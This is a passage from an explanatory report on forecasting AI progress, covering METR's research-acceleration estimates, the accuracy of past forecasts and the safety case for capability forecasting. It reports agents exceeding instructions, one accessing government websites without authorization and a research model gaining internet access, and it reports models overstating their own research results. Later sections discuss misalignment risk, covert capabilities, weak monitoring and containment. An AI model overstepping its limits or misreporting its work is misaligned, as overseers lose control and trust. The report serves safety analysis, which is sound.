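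The uncertainty in METR's estimates also applies to estimates of AI research acceleration. By the first method, a total speedup of 1.3 gives an acceleration of 1.2, and a total speedup of 3 gives 2.4. The all-developer figure of 1.4 gives 1.3. If only half of a doubling in pace is due to AI, the acceleration is 1.4.

Making progress 1.7 times faster is much harder than making employees 1.7 times more productive, because faster employees still have to wait for experiments. In the example above, where α is 0.4, research output would rise 1.7-fold only if research labor became 3.8 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares a fourfold gain in labor to having every technical employee work four hours for each hour on the clock, in meetings as well as in coding. The essay calls it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that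 level.

Trends measured in 2026 already include any speedup from AI. If METR's time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, and AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, it would double about every six months without AI's help. A forecaster who starts from the 3.6-month doubling time and then applies the 1.7-fold speedup would count it twice. A forecast faster than the current trend would be justified only if AI sped up research even more than it does now.

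### The forecasts that followed

The AI Futures Project had not expected a figure this high so soon. In August, even its most aggressive model, using Kokotajlo's values, gave less than a 4% chance that AI research acceleration would reach 1.7 by November. Other informed people were also surprised. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

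On November 10, all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of coming before 2029. They also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues dated SAR in several ways:

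| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in research speed per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that better software alone can sustain the loop | sometime in 2027 |
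| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods give similar dates, but they share much of their evidence. Most rely on data from Anthropic, or on METR's interpretation of it. If Anthropic is unusual, or its employees overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason. However, most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speedup from automation, so their dates will be too late if the feedback loop is accelerating.

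February 2027 is the least convincing date. To get it, the forecasters discard every simulation that did not reach 1.7 by November, which treats an uncertain estimate as a known fact. If the model gave an estimate such a low probability, that estimate should usually move the forecast only part of the way. Suppose METR's findings were five times as likely if the true figure was at least 1.7 as if it was lower. A prior chance of 4% would then rise to about 17%. Someone who thinks the model was wrong can reasonably put the chance much higher, but then the simulations that match November's figure are also a doubtful guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's error but could not reach a firm conclusion. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

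### Has AI really caused most of the speedup?

Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings but later changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast even with no change in AI's help. If the total speedup is a factor of 2, AI and everything else would account for a factor of about 1.6.

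The distinction matters for forecasting even if AI's help is the reason for the extra chips. Anthropic can move chips from other uses to experiments only until there are none left to move. After that, the supply of chips for experiments can grow no faster than Anthropic's total computing. A speedup from this source would be temporary, like the early growth of reinforcement learning.

Staff estimates of AI's help seem too high to take literally. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times as fast on average. Tadepalli considers a lower figure of 7, which in Greenblatt's model would speed up AI research by a factor of about 1.6. But if doubling everyone's speed is worth as much as quadrupling the team, a team working 7 times as fast is worth as much as a team 49 times as large at the original speed. Anthropic should then prefer to lose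 98% of its researchers rather than its best AI models, and Tadepalli doubts that the researchers would agree.

OpenAI asked its staff about such trades directly in a survey. The median offer to have the best agents rather than the older GPT-5.2 was 40% of a team's headcount, or 30% of its computing. By the same reasoning, these answers imply a labor speedup of about 1.3 times, which multiplies the pace of progress by only 1.10 to 1.12. This estimate is probably too low because it leaves out the help researchers already got from GPT-5.2, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. It also describes OpenAI, and Anthropic may use AI differently.

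Code output suggests a larger effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, researchers' output has more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree. Kwa's assumption about the new code is a strong one, because code now takes little effort to write and people may keep code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand.

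Google's recovery is also modest evidence against a powerful feedback loop at the leading companies. By November, its new Gemini models were competitive with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, although its public models had been far behind six months earlier. Tadepalli argues that this would be hard to explain if better internal AI were already the main source of progress, since Google's internal models were presumably weaker than its rivals'. But a company can also catch up by spending more or by copying published ideas.

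Most of this evidence is consistent with AI speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Progress that would take two years without AI's help takes about 22 months at a factor of 1.1 and about 14 months at 1.7.

### Can agents do the research themselves?

At Anthropic, AI mostly helps people do research. EconoTimes reports that METR found AI systems had not yet done major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do such tasks routinely. Two studies from 2026 tested agents on work closer to this.

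In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

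Even a 15% gain could be useful if agents could produce many such gains with little computing power and the gains added up. The exaggerated write-ups make that harder, because somebody has to rerun the experiments to find out which improvements are real, and the reruns use computing power that research is already short of.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions is a very small sample, and people may be especially strict about work on their own topic. Still, the pattern matches OpenAI's internal data, in which agents' success varied greatly with the kind of task.

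These failures are compatible with METR's estimate, because an assistant that can do the engineering but not judge the results can still save researchers a lot of time. They are better evidence against an early SAR, though Epoch AI's test covers a single invention, and Claude Fable 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model by November. But in August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on checkable tasks. If models can learn taste from experiments with clear results, they could move quickly from assisting researchers to replacing them.

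Replacing AI researchers would still not make AI better than experts in every other field. The AI Futures Model assumes that getting from SAR to Top-Expert-Dominating AI mostly takes more AI research, whereas people who expect slower progress often argue that it requires data from outside the field. For example, an automated researcher could improve a training recipe overnight, but it would have to wait for a clinical trial to learn whether a drug works. Tadepalli notes that METR's assessment has no bearing on this disagreement.

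## What have experts and forecasters predicted, and how accurate were they?

Every method of forecasting AI relies on somebody's opinion where data are missing. The AI Futures Project, for example, had to guess how much AI speeds up engineers today and how large that speedup must become. People have made predictions about AI's reasoning for specific dates for years, and many of those dates have passed, so we can check how accurate such opinions have been.

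### Surveys, tournaments and markets

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. Its 2023 round had 2,778 participants from six leading publication venues. A typical respondent might give a milestone a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps require judgment, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* If three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the average is 35% but the median is 10%, and a journalist could fairly report either in a headline.

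Survey respondents usually gain nothing from being right. Tournaments try to improve on surveys by recruiting people with good forecasting records, rewarding accuracy, or making participants defend their numbers. Many include "superforecasters", generalists who did unusually well on earlier questions. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts debated 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts.

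In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 31 cents, the market's probability is 31%. Markets work less well for distant events. A trader who is certain that something won't happen by 2035 can pay 90 cents for a contract that returns $1 in nine years, but a savings account would probably earn more, so the market's probability may stay at 10% even if it is too high. Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this problem by combining its users' stated probabilities without trading.

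### How to score a forecast

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident wrong one scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

For example, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of the Olympiad gold that it achieved in July 2025, and the subject experts gave it 8.6%. The superforecasters' score is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.955, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)², or 0.835. Both are close to 1, the worst possible score. If AI had failed, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, slightly better for the superforecasters. The experts' forecast had the better expected score if the true chance was above about 5.5%, halfway between the two forecasts.

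One outcome can't show whether a forecast gave the right probability, so people average forecasters' scores over many questions. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) averaged AI models' scores over 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best models did better than the human crowd but worse than expert forecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. It is less clear how well they do on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

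### The early forecasts on mathematics

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Professional forecasters on Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes per question. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that they predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, they predicted 57% and the result was 68%. Both results were far in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

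The platform limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which made the misses look worse. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast with no such limit. The June 2022 score was already at the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

The size of the MATH miss was also partly luck. The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva model, which was published on the day the question closed. If it had appeared a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic. A single paper can make a benchmark score jump, so a forecast for an exact date needs a wide range even when the trend is clear.

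The forecasts for the following June were better. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his own prediction and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus did slightly better, while Hypermind was again far off on MMLU. Steinhardt had previously thought that experts underestimated progress more than professional forecasters did. He now suspected that experts predict well when they write down careful numbers but poorly in casual conversation.

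The 2022 tournament supports this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. On MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY and the Olympiad, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which included climate technology and weapons, so the superforecasters' disadvantage was specific to AI.

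Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, also made a well-known bet on the Olympiad. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold within the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They staked credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of it if the event happened, because he had given it twice the probability, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if it did not.

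Yudkowsky won the bet, but he had also thought an AI gold medal improbable. Soon after the bet, traders on Manifold, a play-money market, put the chance at between 40% and 58%, which would have earned a much better Brier score than either man's forecast. The terms of the bet caused some confusion. In a comment on the Manifold question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while his own 8% was for a system built before that summer's contest. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem. Neither of the gold-medal systems of 2025 solved the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest.

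### A survey that got the benchmarks right

Forecasters did much better on 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected predictions between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, count 421 respondents. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, so some of them already knew about the first large jump. Epoch AI compares the median forecasts with the results:

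| Question | Level after o3's announcement | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
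| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right on average, but the Cybench forecast was clearly wrong. Some respondents had thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse from medium to high, which respondents had given only a 30% chance. Many had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with such misuse.

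The revenue forecast was low by almost half, partly because its $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date. Revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and the same 3.4-fold growth from there would have given about $22 billion. The outdated starting figure explains roughly 40% of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

These respondents were not typical. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and most of those with AI experience had five years or less. Their success at forecasting benchmarks shows that people who expect fast progress can forecast it well, but not that experts in general can. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 forecast benchmarks no better than those who expected them later, so forecasting benchmarks well is little evidence that someone is right about general AI.

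The survey's 2026 edition closed on January 25, and its questions run to the end of December. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the questions cover benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research.

### The forecasts for 2026

Other forecasts for 2026 have already proved too low. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) evaluates several forecasts from LEAP, including Todd's own. He predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score on the benchmark was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

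LEAP's spring survey asked experts about METR's 80% time horizon. The longest was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. GPT-6 Astra was already near eight hours in September, if 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

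Forecasters did worst on open problems in mathematics. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years away, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. That would have been about 2050. Todd reports that another survey of more than 1,000 researchers, in December 2024, gave about 2054. OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

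Forecasts from the second half of 2025 were less wrong. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. They gave 20% by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. The Manifold question *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% in July 2025. On isinlor's 2020 Metaculus question, *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*, users gave a 38% chance that the next solution to a Millennium problem would come from AI. Todd's estimate was 7% by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

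Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who correctly predicted it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

### Two forecasters who graded themselves

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that AI would reach a 24-hour time horizon by December. About seven weeks later, she called that forecast much too conservative. She pointed to METR's 19 software tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, though only four reliably.

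Her original forecast was too low because she compromised between the long-run trend and a faster recent one. Using only METR's January doubling time of 131 days would have given a forecast of about 45 hours by December. Astra reached about 40 hours in September, and at the latest measured pace the best model would reach roughly 80 hours by the end of the year. Her March forecast of more than 100 hours may therefore be slightly high, but METR's measurements are too uncertain to be sure.

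In January Cotra also listed things that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by December, and she expected to be right about four in five of them. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. That prediction had failed by the autumn, even though Cotra is a careful forecaster who came third in the AI Digest's 2025 survey.

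The other self-assessment concerns AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared how fast each measured quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At 50%, a change that took six months in the scenario would have taken twelve. SWE-bench scores reached 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's annualized revenue of $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

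Dividing the time between the scenario's publication and a predicted event by the pace gives the adjusted time to that event. The scenario was published in April 2025, 21 months before January 2027. At a 65% pace, the events it predicted for January 2027 would take 32 months and happen in December 2027, and those it predicted for the end of 2027 would happen in the middle of 2029. In July, with more data, the authors revised the pace to about 75%, which moves those dates to August 2027 and December 2028.

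Lifland and colleagues' August update estimated a pace of 70% to 90%, depending on the measure and how they combined the results. Some of the rise may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been slower than predicted. They also acknowledged errors that an estimate of pace can't capture. The scenario predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen. Their largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, which barely rose in the survey they had chosen.

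The authors chose the predictions and graded them themselves, so the percentages are best treated as rough. Still, the scenario was far closer to events than most expert forecasts of the time, and it underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

### What experts expect now, and what they mean by it

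LEAP last forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a survey from April 20 to May 11, 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047, so superforecasters are no longer the more skeptical group.

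The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying it by the chance that AGI does so gives about 40%, and the experts' 25% by 2039 becomes about 20%. LEAP's summer survey asked about the benefits of AI and gave no new date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% in recent decades.

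The founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis, who defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). On November 25, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported that month in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg's term refers roughly to a system that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can, which is a much easier standard to meet than beating nine in ten professionals in every office job at a competitive price. The different definitions therefore explain some of the gap between Legg and LEAP, but probably not all of it, because the gap is more than two decades.

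Other forecasters have also changed their forecasts. In the spring, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. In November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters went further and called a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027.

The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. The researchers predicted full automation of labor 69 years later than machines that outperform people at every task. Wording also matters in a more recent example, the Millennium problems. In June 2026, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.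 Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude satisfies LEAP's wording, which counts substantial help from AI, but not Metaculus' wording, because Claude didn't work independently. The Navier–Stokes result can't count on Metaculus until a peer-reviewed journal publishes it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's first LEAP report presented panelists' answers to one question as the probability of a given scenario. Panelists had actually predicted what share of the panel would later say that the scenario best matched reality. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, could therefore answer 25% while giving rapid progress no chance. After readers objected, the institute corrected the report and the post announcing it, *Introducing LEAP*. AIgazine's article still describes the result as 23% odds of rapid progress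 by 2030.

### Do the errors run in one direction?

For skills that a program can check, most of the large forecasting errors since 2021 have been underestimates. The overestimates have either been small, as with SWE-bench in 2025, or come from people who already expected rapid progress. Revenue forecasts have also been too low, even in AI 2027.

Predictions about how people would respond to AI have more often been too high. Public concern rose far less than the AI Digest's respondents or *AI 2027* predicted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and by September it had settled five. Only the Olympiad gold prediction came true, and the misses included AI making radiologists obsolete, AI writing 90% of code and agents joining the workforce in 2025. Five prominent predictions are a small and biased sample, but Todd also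 finds that company leaders have been somewhat too optimistic, since what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. Most forecasters, by contrast, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output so far.

Technical forecasts can also be too high. In Steinhardt's first contest, progress was slower than expected on recognizing images altered to fool the model. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, finds that its misses were mostly about timing. In 2023 it predicted that within a year somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, but this happened later.

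The underestimates are also less independent than they look. MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems all test mathematics. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and models that write out their working explain most of the surprises, and a forecaster who didn't anticipate the reinforcement learning would have been wrong on a dozen questions. The record is therefore better evidence that people underestimated those two developments than that they will underestimate the next one.

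For checkable skills over the next year or so, this justifies starting from the recent growth rate and going lower only for a specific reason, such as a shortage of chips. Like Cotra, Todd used to compromise between the old trend and the new one, and he says his forecasts improved once he stopped. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, although many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Forecasters should also leave more room for surprisingly fast progress, since several results fell outside ranges meant to contain them 90% of the time.

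Moving every forecast earlier by a fixed amount would be a mistake. Many forecasters have already adjusted, so correcting their forecasts again could overshoot. The case for earlier dates also doesn't extend to questions that depend on employers, governments or public opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the tournament between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so a good record of predicting benchmark results does little to show whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe to trust.

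## Why study the trajectory for the sake of safety?

People who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe may still need to know what next year's models will be able to do. A developer has to decide when to start building a safeguard and when a model is dangerous enough to need it. A safety researcher wants to choose a project that will still matter when it is finished, and a legislator has to decide how far to trust the companies' accounts of their own models. The case for studying the trajectory is that forecasts improve these decisions, even though past forecasts have often been wrong.

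### Safeguards take time to build

The argument from lead time, the time between a warning that an ability is coming and its arrival, runs as follows:

1. Some safeguards take many months to build and test.
2. An ability that arrives before its safeguard can do harm in the meantime.
3. Forecasts can warn of an ability before any model has it.
4. So forecasting lets people start on safeguards earlier, which reduces the harm.

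Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build, and models can now do 40-hour tasks, roughly what METR measured for GPT-6 Astra. When the safeguard is finished, the time horizon will be about 130 hours if it doubles every seven months, or about 400 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. If developers plan for the slower rate and the faster one occurs, a safeguard designed for models that can do three weeks of work will be used on models that can do ten weeks of work.

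The growth rate also determines when to start. The table assumes that the safeguard has to be ready when models can do a working month, or 167 hours:

| Doubling time | Models reach a working month in | A 12-month safeguard started now is | Horizon at which work should have started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months early | 51 hours |
| 3.6 months | 7.4 months | 4.6 months late | 17 hours |

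At the faster pace, the developer should have started work by the time the best models could do 17-hour tasks, which was probably in the spring of 2026. Misjudging the present horizon by a factor of two would move the arrival date by only 3.6 months at that pace, while choosing the wrong doubling time would move it by seven months.

Only some safeguards take a long time to put in place. Cutting off models' internet access, for example, is quick. OpenAI paused its most advanced training on September 20, 2026 and resumed on October 1 with no live internet access for the models in training. Other safeguards need long testing and can fail without anybody noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. If the length of tasks models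 can do doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about eightfold in eleven months. The lead-time argument is therefore much stronger for this kind of safeguard than for one a company can switch on in a week.

### A reassurance that weakens as models improve

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report gives the clearest evidence that safety currently depends on the trajectory. Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low". Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

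Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the "low" rating by claiming, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. It also claims that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

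In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from the July models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the alignment training and the safeguards, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

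Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe unnoticed, a 10% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is the product of these, 0.1%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to do it, and nothing else has changed, the risk is 2.5%, or 25 times as high. Better alignment or monitoring could offset the increase, but someone would have to show that it had. Without that evidence, the first estimate is reassuring only until models become more capable, and estimating when that will happen requires a forecast of capabilities.

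METR's review covered models as of July 15 but came out on October 20. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 85% in that time, so a reassurance based on the models' limited capabilities was already partly out of date when METR published it.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The review is therefore weak evidence about how large the risk was, but better evidence about the basis for the reassurance, since the reviewers had Anthropic's fullest written case and still relied mainly on what the models couldn't do.

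### Thresholds and disappearing tests

AI companies have promised to apply stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability. To keep this promise, a company needs good tests to detect when a model has reached the threshold, and enough warning to have the safeguards ready by then.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. The company will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. A company that tests only the finished model will be too late to comply with the Critical rule, so it has to estimate during training how capable the model will become.

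Astra was the first model to which OpenAI applied the Critical rule for cybersecurity. On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was delaying the model. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold, and on September 1, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

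The public therefore had 25 days between the first report and the confirmation, though OpenAI may have expected the result earlier. Twenty-five days is enough time to postpone a release, but not to repair much of the world's software.

Showing that a model is below a threshold is getting harder, because evaluators need tasks that the model fails. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, having seen it misread subtle instructions and make poor choices on an open-ended research task. METR also found the results consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend, and a little extra evidence from Anthropic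 supported this. Knowing the trajectory thus partly made up for a test that could no longer establish an upper limit.

The same problem had arisen with Claude Opus 4.6. The model got top scores on Anthropic's tests for automated research, so the company relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers. METR (2026) objected in May that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted that the risk was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field since its release. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but such evidence gives no lead time because it arrives only after a model is released.

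Harder tests are expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than $1 million. If the project takes six months, the models' time horizon will more than triple before it is finished, at the present pace. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of their November update for METR that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

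Forecasting cannot fully replace the missing tests. An evaluator who assumes a new model follows the trend will miss one that is far above it, which is the kind most likely to cross a threshold early.

### What OpenAI's pause shows about foresight

In August, OpenAI slowed Astra's release because of what it thought the model might be able to do, but in September it paused training in response to incidents that had already occurred. A research model had gained limited internet access, and the company had disclosed cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

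During the pause, OpenAI also held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company's head of safety systems said that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. A forecaster could have foreseen the general problem, because longer tasks require an agent to keep going when something blocks it, and an agent that keeps going is more likely to find a way around a restriction. But extrapolating task length would not have predicted which restriction the model would get around, or when.

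The reviews that followed were partly meant to move such checks earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that a safety case should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. To write one for a training run, developers have to predict what the model will be able to do by the end of the run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the new defenses, in which the company's strongest models continually test the containment and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

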